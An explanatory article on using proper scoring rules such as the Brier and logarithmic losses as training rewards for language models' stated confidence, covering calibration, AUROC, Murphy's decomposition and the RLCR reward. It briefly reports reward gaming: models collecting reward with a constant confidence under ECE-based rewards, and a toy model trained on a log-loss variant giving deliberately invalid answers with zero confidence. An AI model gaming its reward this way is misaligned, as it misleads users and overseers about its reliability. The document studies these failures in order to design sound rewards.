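# Proper scoring rules as rewards for language-model confidence: why a constant prediction is sub-optimal and how this is checked

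## Rewarding a model for the confidence it states

A proper scoring rule is a formula that grades a stated probability against what happened, and on average gives the best grade to a forecaster who states the true probability. Meteorologists devised such rules to grade weather forecasts, and economists and psychologists later used them to find out what people believe. More recently, AI researchers have begun to use them as rewards in training language models, so that a model learns to say how likely its answers are to be right.

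A model's stated confidence is a number between 0 and 1 that it writes after its answer, as the probability that the answer is correct. For example, a model might answer a question about an obscure painter's birthplace with "Ghent" and add "0.3". In forecasting, the number is the probability that some event will happen. Other systems often act on this number. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* that software that routes answers by their stated confidence will let a confident error through the filter that should catch it.

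The usual way of training a model to reason, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, gives the model no incentive to state its confidence accurately. A program compares the model's answer with a reference answer and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. A correct answer therefore receives 1 whether the model states a confidence of 0.3 or 0.99, and a wrong answer receives 0 either way. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, point out that this scheme also never penalizes guessing, because a lucky guess receives the same reward as a well-founded answer, and a mistake receives the same reward as an admission of ignorance.

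Some models express confidence through the probability with which they pick each of several options, and for them the same reward is harmful. Say option A is right 70% of the time and option B 30%. A model that picks A with probability x earns 0.7x + 0.3(1 − x) = 0.3 + 0.4x on average, which is highest at x = 1. Training therefore pushes the model toward complete certainty in A, even though A is wrong 30% of the time. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts overconfidence from this type of reward because the reward targets only accuracy.

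### What makes a scoring rule proper

Here c is the stated confidence, y is the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong), and p is the probability that y = 1. Once the model has written its answer, that answer is either right or wrong, so the uncertainty is that of a predictor with limited information and limited computation, as Damani and colleagues note. The per-question probability p is therefore the chance of success on one particular question, given the information and computation available to the model.

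A scoring rule S(c, y) assigns a number to each pair of confidence and outcome. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, treat that number as a penalty, while Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat it as a reward. Only the sign differs. In what follows a loss is better when it is lower, and the matching reward is its negative. The rule is proper if, for every p and every c,

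expected S(p, y) ≤ expected S(c, y),

where y equals 1 with probability p. In words, no statement does better than the true probability. The rule is strictly proper if equality holds only at c = p, so that every other statement does worse. Training needs the strict version. A reward that ignores c altogether passes the weaker test, since all values of c tie, and the 1-or-0 reward for a written answer is such a case.

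Two strictly proper rules matter most here:

- Brier loss: (c − y)²
- Logarithmic loss: −log c if y = 1, and −log(1 − c) if y = 0

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, introduced the Brier score at the US Weather Bureau. He wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by announcing something other than what they expected. His version adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it gives twice the modern figure. The logarithmic rule goes back to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952. Waghmare and Ziegel credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the general idea of a proper scoring rule, in 1956.

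A few lines of algebra show that the Brier loss is strictly proper. With probability p the answer is right and the loss is (1 − c)²; otherwise the loss is c². The expected loss on the question is therefore

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²
= c² − 2pc + p
= p(1 − p) + (c − p)².

The first term does not contain c. It is the loss that remains even when c = p, and it is largest, at 0.25, when the answer is as likely to be right as wrong. The second term is the squared distance between the stated and the true probability, and it is zero only at c = p. So the model minimizes its expected loss on a single question by stating p. For the logarithmic loss, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to c is −p/c + (1 − p)/(1 − c), which is also zero only at c = p.

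Expected losses on a question with p = 0.7 look like this (with natural logarithms):

| Stated confidence | Brier loss | Logarithmic loss | Absolute loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

The last column is absolute loss, the distance between c and y, which is not proper, although its square is. Its expected value is p + c(1 − 2p), a straight line in c, so the minimum always lies at one end. An exercise in the teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) shows that the best statement is therefore 1 whenever p is above one half and 0 whenever it is below. A model that learned from absolute loss would end up stating certainty about everything.

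The Brier column also shows that the incentive is weak near the optimum. Stating a confidence 0.2 away from the optimum adds 0.04 to the expected loss, and stating one 0.05 away adds only 0.0025. The logarithmic loss differs most from the Brier loss at the extremes, where it has no upper limit. A model that states a confidence of 1 and is wrong receives an infinite loss, compared with a loss of 1 under the Brier rule.

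### Calibration and discrimination

Besides a loss, papers on stated confidence usually report whether the stated confidences match the model's accuracy on average and whether they separate right answers from wrong ones. A model can do well on one of these measures and poorly on the other. Suppose a model answers 20 questions. On ten of them it states a confidence of 0.9 and gets eight right, and on the other ten it states 0.6 and gets four right.

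The base rate is the share of successes over the whole set, here 12 out of 20, or 0.6.

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about nine in ten of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.9 should be right. The example model is overconfident in both groups. The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Answers are grouped into bins by stated confidence, and the ECE is the average gap between mean confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, weighted by bin size. For the example model, it is ½ × |0.9 − 0.8| + ½ × |0.6 − 0.4| = 0.15. The ECE can change with the number of bins; Damani and colleagues use ten.

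Discrimination is how well confidence ranks successes above failures. Its usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as how often a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. Ties count half, as *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) specifies. The example has 12 right and 8 wrong answers, which makes 96 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 48 pairs, the wrong answer does in 8, and the two tie in 40. AUROC is therefore (48 + 20)/96, or about 0.71, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance.

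AUROC depends only on the order of the model's stated confidences, so halving them all, to 0.45 and 0.3, would leave it at 0.71 but raise the ECE to 0.225.

### From a score to training

In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses, a reward function scores them, and an algorithm updates the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a common algorithm for this, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of responses to one prompt from the current model and computes a reward for each. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO raises the probability of a response, including the words and digits that state the model's confidence, if its advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative.

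Suppose a model gives two right and two wrong responses to a question, and in each pair one response states a confidence of 0.3 and the other 0.99. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, GRPO gives both right responses an advantage of +1 and both wrong ones −1, whatever their confidence. Under a Brier reward, −(c − y)², the right responses get −0.49 and almost 0, and the wrong ones get −0.09 and −0.98. The average is −0.39, so GRPO would reinforce the wrong answer at 0.3 and discourage the right answer at 0.3, which is a problem if the model should also learn to answer correctly. Damani and colleagues therefore add the Brier reward to the 1-or-0 reward, a method they call RLCR.

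### Could one number collect the full reward?

A model that gets 60% of its questions right could state a confidence of 0.6 every time instead of judging each question. Its confidence would then match its accuracy, but would it earn the full reward?

The worry is natural because ECE, probably the most familiar measure of calibration, cannot detect this shortcut. If the model with 20 questions stated 0.6 for every answer, all its answers would fall into one bin, of which 60% are right, and its ECE would drop from 0.15 to zero. Its AUROC would also drop, from 0.71 to 0.5, because every pair of a right and a wrong answer would tie. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROC alongside ECE for this reason. *JUCAL* (2026) attributes the problem to ECE not being a proper scoring rule, since replacing every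 confidence with the average accuracy gives a perfect ECE while discarding all the information about individual cases.

ECE can rank a useless constant above a very good estimate. Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, imagine a model that is right half the time and an estimator that gives 0.75 to each right answer and 0.25 to each wrong one. The estimator separates the two groups perfectly, yet its ECE is 0.25, while a constant 0.5 has an ECE of zero. The Brier loss ranks the estimator higher, with a loss of 0.0625 compared with 0.25 for the constant.

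Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated a less extreme comparison in *Calibration Is Not Enough*. They gave each of 100,000 questions its own success probability, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and drew ten answers per question. A constant 0.5 had an ECE of 0.00, a Brier loss of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.50. An estimator that stated each question's own success probability had an ECE of 0.01, a Brier loss of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83. (Confusingly, the paper labels this second estimator "constant", because it does not vary between answers to the same question.) ECE alone gives no reason to choose the second estimator over the first, but Brier loss and AUROC both favour it. Its Brier loss of 0.17 matches the algebra above, since the average of p(1 − p) over evenly spread values of p is 1/6.

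Real models can start out close to a constant prediction. Damani and colleagues used the 1-or-0 reward to train a model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. The model got 63% of the test questions right, with an ECE of 0.37, a Brier loss of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. We would expect these figures from a model that states a confidence of 1, or very nearly 1, on every question, because its ECE and Brier loss would both equal its share of wrong answers. Learning to state 0.63 every time instead would eliminate its calibration error, but users still couldn't tell which answers to trust. So if ECE falls during training, the model may have learned only its average accuracy.

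Brier had already considered the same shortcut for weather forecasters. He showed that a forecaster who always repeats one figure scores best by choosing the frequency of rain. In his example, it rained on three of ten forecasts, and a constant 0.3 would have scored 0.42 on his doubled scale, where lower is better. The actual forecasts, which varied from day to day, scored 0.19.

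## Ten questions scored two ways: one constant or a probability for each

Brier's example covers only ten forecasts, so a varying forecast might win by luck. To see what happens on average, suppose we know that a model has a 0.9 chance of answering each of five easy questions correctly and a 0.3 chance on each of five hard ones. On average it gets 4.5 of the easy questions and 1.5 of the hard ones right, so the base rate is 0.6.

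The expected Brier loss on one question is p(1 − p) + (c − p)². A model that states 0.6 every time misses p by 0.3 on every question, which adds 0.09 to each loss:

| Stated confidence | Loss on an easy question | Loss on a hard question | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 on every question | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 on easy, 0.3 on hard | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

Other constants do worse than 0.6. Stating 0.5 or 0.7 throughout gives an average loss of 0.25, and stating 0.9 throughout gives 0.33.

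These are expected losses, so the constant can still have the lower loss on a single run. This happens whenever the model gets at most one more easy question right than hard ones, or in about 11% of runs.

### The gap is the variance of the probabilities

The gap of 0.09 is the variance of the ten probabilities, and the same holds for any set of questions. Let m be the mean of p over the set. If the model states the same c on every question, its average expected loss is

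L(c) = mean of p(1 − p) + mean of (c − p)².

Now write c − p as (c − m) − (p − m) and square it. The cross term, −2(c − m)(p − m), averages to zero because p − m does. The other two terms average to (c − m)² and to the variance of p, so

L(c) = mean of p(1 − p) + Var(p) + (c − m)².

On the ten questions, a constant prediction c has an expected loss of 0.15 + 0.09 + (c − 0.6)². A model would lose the 0.15 even if it stated p on each question. The 0.09 is the variance of p across the questions, and no choice of c removes it. Choosing c = 0.6 removes the last term. The first two terms always add up to m(1 − m), where m is the base rate, so the loss of the best constant depends only on the base rate. Here it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

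The identity also gives the size of the incentive. If the probabilities were 0.65 and 0.55 instead of 0.9 and 0.3, the base rate would still be 0.6, but using separate probabilities would lower the loss only from 0.24 to 0.2375. With probabilities of 1 and 0.2, it would lower the loss to 0.08. A model trained on questions of nearly equal difficulty therefore gains very little reward by telling them apart, even though the reward is strictly proper.

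### The same result for every strictly proper rule

Under any scoring rule, the expected loss from stating c is p × S(c, 1) + (1 − p) × S(c, 0), which is linear in p. A constant's average expected loss over a set of questions therefore equals its expected loss on a single question with the mean probability m. If the rule is strictly proper, the best constant is m, and stating p gives a strictly lower expected loss on every question where p differs from m. So the best constant has a higher average expected loss than separate probabilities unless all the probabilities are equal.

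Gneiting and Raftery give a more geometric account, building on work by McCarthy and by the statistician Leonard Savage, whose paper on the subject appeared in 1971. In reward form, they show, every regular strictly proper rule for a yes-or-no outcome comes from a strictly convex function G:

S(c, 1) = G(c) + (1 − c)G′(c)
S(c, 0) = G(c) − cG′(c)

("Regular" rules out infinite scores except for a forecast that gave zero probability to what happened.) The expected reward for stating c is then G(c) + (p − c)G′(c), which is the height at p of the tangent to G at c. The expected reward for stating p is G(p), which is higher whenever c differs from p, because a strictly convex curve lies above each of its tangents except where they touch.

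For the Brier reward, G(p) = −p(1 − p). The tangent at p = 0.6 touches the curve at −0.24 and has slope 0.2, so it passes through −0.18 at p = 0.9 and −0.30 at p = 0.3. The curve is at −0.09 and −0.21 at the same two points. These values are the losses in the table with the sign changed.

For the logarithmic rule, G(p) = p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p). The constant 0.6 has an expected loss of 0.673 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Separate probabilities have expected losses of 0.325 on easy questions and 0.611 on hard ones, or 0.468 on average. The gap of 0.205 nats is now the mutual information between a question's difficulty and its outcome, rather than a variance. Mutual information measures how much knowing one reveals about the other.

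A 1989 result by Schervish, which Gneiting and Raftery also discuss, connects these gaps to decisions. Suppose a user accepts an answer if its stated confidence is above a threshold t. The penalty is t for accepting a wrong answer and 1 − t for rejecting a right one. The Brier loss is twice the average penalty over all thresholds between 0 and 1.

If the model always states 0.6, a user with a threshold of 0.5 accepts all ten answers. On average four are wrong, for a total loss of 4 × 0.5 = 2. If the model states 0.9 for the easy questions and 0.3 for the hard ones, the user accepts only the easy answers. On average 0.5 accepted answers are wrong and 1.5 rejected answers are right, for a total loss of 2 × 0.5 = 1. A user with a threshold of 0.2 or 0.95 would make the same decisions either way, so the constant adds no loss there. The Brier rule weights all thresholds equally, while the logarithmic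 rule weights each threshold t in proportion to 1/(t(1 − t)), which gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1.

### What the model can tell about the questions

So far the model has separated the easy questions from the hard ones without error. Suppose instead that it sorts them into two groups of five but misplaces one easy question and one hard one. The "easy" group then holds four easy questions and one hard one, with an average probability of (4 × 0.9 + 0.3)/5 = 0.78. The "hard" group averages 0.42.

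If the model knows only which pile each question is in, it should state 0.78 for one pile and 0.42 for the other. Its expected loss is then (0.78 × 0.22 + 0.42 × 0.58)/2 = 0.2076. This is 0.0324 lower than the constant's 0.24, and the difference equals the variance of the two pile averages. Sorting 80% of the questions correctly therefore gives only 36% of the gain from perfect sorting.

Holzmann and Eulert (2014) proved the general version in *The role of the information set for forecasting*. Under a strictly proper rule, the best forecast is the probability of the outcome given the available information, and any other forecast based on that information has a worse expected score. More information improves the best expected score unless it leaves the forecast unchanged. For example, knowing a question's topic doesn't improve the score if the model does equally well on every topic.

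All three ways of answering so far (0.6 throughout, 0.78 and 0.42, 0.9 and 0.3) are perfectly calibrated in the long run. They differ only in how much information they use, so calibration alone can't distinguish them. Holzmann and Eulert describe the same difficulty in finance, where banks estimate a limit that a portfolio's losses should exceed on, say, only 1% of days. A limit based on the long-run distribution of returns and one that accounts for recent returns can both be exceeded on the right share of days. Under a suitable scoring rule, the better-informed estimate has a lower average penalty.

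Extra information also cannot hurt a forecaster, because a better-informed forecaster can imitate a less informed one by adding randomness, as Bröcker (2008) explains in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*. For example, a model that can sort the ten questions perfectly could mislabel one in five on purpose and state 0.78 and 0.42, as a model that can only sort four in five correctly would. The less informed model cannot produce the perfect forecasts.

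But a model can score worse than the constant if it overrates its information. If it sorts four questions in five correctly but still states 0.9 and 0.3, its loss rises from 0.2076 to 0.222. If it sorts only three in five correctly, the piles average 0.66 and 0.54, and stating 0.9 and 0.3 gives a loss of 0.294, which is worse than saying 0.6 every time. The theorem describes the best use of the model's information, which training may not produce.

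A constant is optimal when the model has no information that separates the questions, or when the questions all have the same probability p. For fair coin flips p is always 0.5, and no forecaster without advance knowledge of the flips can get below an expected Brier loss of 0.25. The notes *Proper Scoring Rules* include an exercise in which Alice and Babur predict a series of independent events that all have the same probability p. Alice states p every time and Babur states some other number, so under a strictly proper rule Alice has the better score in the long run.

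The result also requires that the outcomes not depend on what the model reports. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956, and prove that ordinary proper scoring rules generally fail without it. A model that chooses its own answers can violate the assumption, for instance by answering wrongly on purpose and stating a confidence of 0.

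### Rewards under which a constant can win

Absolute loss rewards certainty. On the ten questions, its lowest average is 0.20, which the model gets by stating 1 on the easy questions and 0 on the hard ones. Stating the true probabilities gives an average loss of 0.30, and the best constant, 1, gives 0.40. The constant has a higher loss here only because the probabilities lie on both sides of one half.

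If the model instead gets the hard questions right 60% of the time, a confidence of 1 on all ten questions has an average absolute loss of 0.25, while the true probabilities, 0.9 and 0.6, have a loss of 0.33. No other set of confidences has a lower loss than the constant 1. Gneiting and Raftery warn against a closely related reward, the linear score, which equals the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. This score is not proper, although it seems reasonable.

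The zero-one score is proper but not strictly proper. It gives 1 if the outcome that the forecaster rated more likely happens and 0 otherwise. On the set with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, a constant 0.7 gets the same score as the true probabilities, because both always rate a right answer as more likely than a wrong one. Using this score as a reward would therefore not move a model away from the constant.

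Rewarding low ECE over a batch of answers is even worse. If the model answered the ten questions many times, reporting 0.6 throughout and reporting the true probabilities would both give an ECE of zero. In a single batch of ten, however, the expected ECE is about 0.09 for the constant and 0.15 for the true probabilities. The constant's ECE is the distance between 0.6 and the share of right answers in the whole batch, so a surplus of right answers in one group can cancel a deficit in the other. The true probabilities, 0.9 and 0.3, put the two groups in separate bins, where their errors add up. A model trained on this reward in small batches would therefore earn more by reporting 0.6 for every question than by reporting the true probabilities.

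### Murphy's decomposition and the skill score

The Brier score depends on how closely stated confidences match the frequency of right answers, and on how much that frequency differs from one stated confidence to another. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the score as lowest only when predicted probabilities match the true frequencies. This needs qualifying because a constant 0.6 also matches the frequency of right answers.

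The meteorologist Allan Murphy separated these two contributions. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, split the Brier score into measures of uncertainty, reliability and resolution. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives the formulas. Group the answers by stated confidence. Let w be a group's share of all answers, c its stated confidence, f its share of right answers and b the base rate. Then

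Brier loss = reliability − resolution + uncertainty,

where

- reliability = sum of w(c − f)²
- resolution = sum of w(f − b)²
- uncertainty = b(1 − b)

Reliability measures miscalibration, so a lower value is better despite the name. It resembles ECE, but with squared gaps. Resolution measures how far the groups' outcome rates are from the base rate, and ECE has no equivalent term. Uncertainty is the loss of the best constant prediction.

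Uncertainty also serves as the yardstick for skill over the best constant, which is the fraction by which a model's Brier loss is below that of the constant:

skill = 1 − (Brier loss)/(b(1 − b)).

Stating the true probabilities on the ten questions gives a skill of 1 − 0.15/0.24 = 37.5%. The table uses expected frequencies to compare this with other ways of answering. Uncertainty is 0.24 in every row.

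| Stated confidence | Reliability | Resolution | Brier loss | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 on every question | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0% |
| 0.9 on easy, 0.3 on hard | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 37.5% |
| 0.78 and 0.42, one in five missorted | 0 | 0.0324 | 0.2076 | 13.5% |
| 0.9 and 0.3, one in five missorted | 0.0144 | 0.0324 | 0.222 | 7.5% |
| 0.9 on every question | 0.09 | 0 | 0.33 | −37.5% |
| 0.3 on easy, 0.9 on hard | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.51 | −112.5% |

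A model beats the constant exactly when its resolution is larger than its reliability term. The last row has the worst loss in the table, yet its resolution is as high as that of the true probabilities. The model separates easy from hard questions perfectly but assigns them the wrong probabilities. Replacing each 0.3 with 0.9 and each 0.9 with 0.3 would reduce the loss to 0.15. The same kind of correction turns a constant 0.9 into a constant 0.6, which has a skill of zero. The forecast-verification specialists Zhu and Ebert make the general point that statistical correction can always repair reliability but cannot improve resolution.

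Siegert shows that the three terms are differences between average scores. Reliability is the loss of the model's forecasts minus their loss after recalibration, which replaces each stated value with the observed frequency for that value. Resolution is the loss of the constant base rate minus the loss of the recalibrated forecasts. For the model that missorts one question in five and states 0.9 and 0.3, the loss is 0.222 for its own forecasts, 0.2076 after recalibration and 0.24 for the constant. Bröcker had already proved that a decomposition of this kind exists for every strictly proper score. With the logarithmic rule, forecasting the true probabilities gives an uncertainty of 0.673, a resolution of 0.205 and a reliability term of zero.

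Siegert also warns about forecasts that rarely repeat a value. If a model states ten different numbers on ten questions, each group of equal forecasts holds one answer, so each observed frequency is 0 or 1. Resolution then equals uncertainty, as if the model had perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones, and the whole Brier loss counts as miscalibration. Grouping nearby values into bins avoids this, but the three terms no longer add up exactly to the Brier loss of the original forecasts.

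The skill score is useful because raw Brier losses depend heavily on the questions. The blog post *Can you cheat the Brier score?* discusses the forecasting platform Metaculus, for which Anthony Aguirre reported a Brier score of 0.072 on about 80 questions. That is much better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%, but a constant forecast would also have scored about 0.07 if 92% of the questions had turned out the same way. The post points out that a rival platform could get a better score just by asking questions with more certain answers, such as whether people would land on Mars by 2020 instead of by 2030.

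A model can achieve a skill of at most 37.5% on the ten questions without more information than the probabilities contain. To reach 100%, it would need information that shows in advance which answers are right. A low skill may therefore mean that the model does not use the information it has, or that little information is available.

A positive skill can also be less impressive than it looks, because the base rate is easy to beat. Siegert recommends a stronger reference where one is available. In forecasts of European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009, he measured a resolution of 0.079 degrees against the long-run distribution, but only 0.043 against a simple forecast from the previous summer's temperature. The unit is degrees because he used a score related to the Brier score that applies to quantities. For a language model, the stronger reference might be one constant per subject. If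 the five easy questions were all arithmetic and the five hard ones all about obscure painters, a model could reach a skill of 37.5% by recognizing the subject and stating a fixed probability for each.

The skill score is better suited to reporting results than to training. Gneiting and Raftery note that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. This happens when the base rate b comes from the same outcomes the model is forecasting, because dividing by b(1 − b) then gives some batches more weight than others. Murphy showed that the benefit of misreporting under the Brier skill score becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows, so the plain Brier reward is safer mainly when training batches are small.

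### Can a model learn 0.9 from outcomes of 0 and 1?

One might object that a model has no probability such as 0.9 to learn. Each answer in training is either right or wrong, so every outcome is 1 or 0, and a perfect predictor would state only those two numbers.

A perfect predictor would state 1 for every right answer and 0 for every wrong one, and its Brier loss would be zero. A model that cannot tell ten answers apart, nine right and one wrong, has to give them all the same confidence. If it states 1, its average loss is 0.10. If it states 0.9, the average loss is 0.09, the lowest possible with a single number. The derivative of the loss (c − y)² with respect to the confidence c is 2(c − y), so at c = 0.9 each of the nine right answers pushes the confidence up with a strength of 0.2, and the wrong one pushes it down with a strength of 1.8. These pushes cancel only at 0.9, so training moves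 the confidence toward that value even though every outcome y is either 0 or 1.

*ConfTuner* (2025) proves a version of this for language models that train on right-or-wrong labels. The model assigns probabilities to a fixed list of confidence values and is scored on that distribution with a form of the Brier score. The expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the value closest to the true chance of a correct answer, given the question. Varying the confidence by question can beat a constant even when the list is coarse. If the list contained only 0, 0.5 and 1, the best choice on the ten questions would be 1 for the easy ones and 0.5 for the hard ones, with a loss of 0.175, compared with 0.25 for the best constant, 0.5.

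The objection is right that p need not depend only on the question. *Can you cheat the Brier score?* mentions the view that a skilled enough team with enough resources could predict most events exactly, so it makes little sense to speak of an event's true probability. Holzmann and Eulert's theorem requires only the probability given the forecaster's information, so two models with different information can have different optimal confidences for the same answer. As a model learns to recognize more of its mistakes, its optimal confidences move toward 0 and 1.

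A model trained repeatedly on the same questions may memorize which of its answers were right. It then scores best on those questions by stating a confidence of 0 or 1. It doesn't have that information for new questions, so continuing to state 0 or 1 would make it overconfident.

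## RLCR: a Brier term added to the reward for correct answers

RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, combines the 1-or-0 reward with the Brier reward. Damani and colleagues presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. With c as the stated confidence and y as the outcome, the reward is

R = y − (c − y)².

The reward for a correct answer is 1 − (1 − c)², which rises from 0 to 1 as the confidence c rises, and the reward for a wrong answer is −c², which falls from 0 to −1. In the earlier example with four responses, the two correct answers now get 0.51 and almost 1, and the two wrong ones get −0.09 and −0.98. The average is 0.11, so GRPO reinforces both correct answers and discourages both wrong ones, which it did not do with the Brier reward alone.

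A wrong answer never gets a higher reward than a right one, but the two rewards are equal when both answers have a stated confidence of 0. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), a paper on tool-using agents, warns that this overlap may make learning sensitive to the training data. One of its remedies is to give the Brier term a weight of one third. The reward is then at least two thirds for a right answer and still at most 0 for a wrong one.

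### Proof of the two incentives

The paper proves that, for any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the answer's chance of being right. It also proves that, when confidence is set this way for every answer, the expected reward is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

Let p be the chance that a particular answer is right. The expected value of y is p, and the expected Brier loss is p(1 − p) + (c − p)², so the expected reward is

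p − p(1 − p) − (c − p)² = p² − (c − p)².

Only the last term contains c, and it is zero when c = p, which proves the first part. The remaining term, p², increases with p, which proves the second part. If "Ghent" has a 0.5 chance of being right and "Bruges" 0.3, the maximum expected reward is 0.25 for "Ghent" and 0.09 for "Bruges". A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 gets a reward of 0.

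Damani and colleagues prove a more general version for rewards of the form λy − S(c, y), where S is a proper loss and λ is the weight on correctness. When the model states c = p, the expected reward changes with p at the rate

λ − S(p, 1) + S(p, 0).

The second part of the theorem therefore holds only if S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p. For the Brier loss, the difference is 1 − 2p, which is at most 1, so RLCR's weight of 1 is just large enough. For the logarithmic loss, the difference is log((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no finite weight is enough. In a toy experiment, a model trained with the logarithmic version learned to give invalid answers with zero confidence.

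Because the weight is only just large enough, RLCR gives little reward for progress on very hard questions. Raising the chance of success from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.01 to the best expected reward, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.19. With the 1-or-0 reward, either change adds 0.1.

According to a footnote to the theorem, a written answer is already right or wrong, so p can only be the probability that it is right given what the model can tell. "Most likely to be right" must be read the same way. Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, criticize RLCR because each individual outcome pushes the confidence toward 0 or 1. But over answers that the model cannot tell apart, those pushes balance when the confidence equals the share of answers that are right.

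### What a constant earns

If a model states p on every question, its average expected reward is the mean of p². If it states the same c every time and the base rate is m, the average is

2cm − c² = m² − (c − m)².

The best constant is again m, the mean of p, and it gives an expected reward of m². Reporting each question's own p gives the mean of p², which is larger by the variance of p, the same gap as under the Brier reward alone. On the ten questions with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, separate probabilities give (0.81 + 0.09)/2 = 0.45 and the constant gives 0.36. Both figures include 0.6 from the correctness term.

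The model can also raise its reward by answering more questions correctly. A model that gave every question the same confidence would also reach 0.45 if its accuracy rose from 60% to 67% and it changed its stated confidence to match. A rising RLCR reward during training is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned to distinguish questions it is likely to get right from those it is likely to get wrong.

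### The same reward as an average over thresholds

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, arrive at the same reward from the question of when a model should abstain. They start from a scheme in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). The prompt names a threshold t and tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, so at a threshold of 0.9 a mistake costs 9. The expected reward for answering is

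p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is above t. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* uses the name behavioral calibration for the resulting conduct, in which a model adjusts its answers to the required confidence without having to state a number.

Wu and colleagues trained a model directly on this scheme, putting a random threshold in the prompt for each training question, but the model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) later traced much of this failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When they removed that division and limited the size of the penalty, their trained model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49% as the threshold went from 0.1 to 0.9.

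Wu and colleagues instead had the model state a confidence c, with a fixed rule that accepts the answer if c is at least t and abstains otherwise. They also rescaled the rewards to keep them bounded: 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for abstaining. If p is the probability that the answer is right, answering has an expected reward of 2p − 1, which is still higher than the reward for abstaining exactly when p is above t.

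Now suppose that users' thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The response counts as an answer for every threshold up to c and as an abstention for every threshold above it. Abstaining over the range from c to 1 contributes

∫ (2t − 1) dt = c − c²,

and answering contributes c if the answer is right and −c if it is wrong. The average reward is therefore 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. These are RLCR's rewards, because 1 − (1 − c)² = 2c − c². The calculation is a reward version of Schervish's result. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) contains the matching integral for penalties, which gives the Brier loss.

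This derivation also shows where a constant loses reward. If a model always states 0.6, a user with a threshold below 0.6 accepts every answer and a user with a higher threshold accepts none, so no user can accept only the easy answers. On the ten questions, a user with a threshold of 0.6 earns an average of 0.2 per question whether they accept or abstain. With separate probabilities, the same user accepts the easy answers, which earn an average of 0.8 each, and abstains on the hard ones for 0.2 each, which averages 0.5 per question. This advantage of 0.3 falls linearly to zero at thresholds of 0.3 and 0.9. Plotted against the threshold, it forms a triangle with an area of 0.09, which equals the variance of the ten probabilities.

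### Training on questions with missing evidence

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight base model, on 20,000 questions from a modified version of HotpotQA. Each question came with eight paragraphs, which included both, one or neither of the two paragraphs needed for the answer, in equal thirds of the data. The questions therefore differ in difficulty, and the model can in principle detect this from the text. Only an exact match with the reference answer counted as correct. They trained a separate copy of the model on 15,000 problems with numerical answers from Big-Math, a large collection of mathematics problems.

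The RLCR model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and finally its confidence. The training algorithm was a version of GRPO with 32 responses per question and no division by the standard deviation. For comparison, the researchers trained a model with the 1-or-0 reward alone and asked it for a confidence only at test time. They then tried four other ways of getting a confidence for that model's answers:

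- a second 7B model, trained with logarithmic loss to predict whether the answer is right
- the same kind of classifier, trained with Brier loss
- a linear probe, which predicts correctness from the model's internal activations
- the average probability that the model gave to the tokens of its answer

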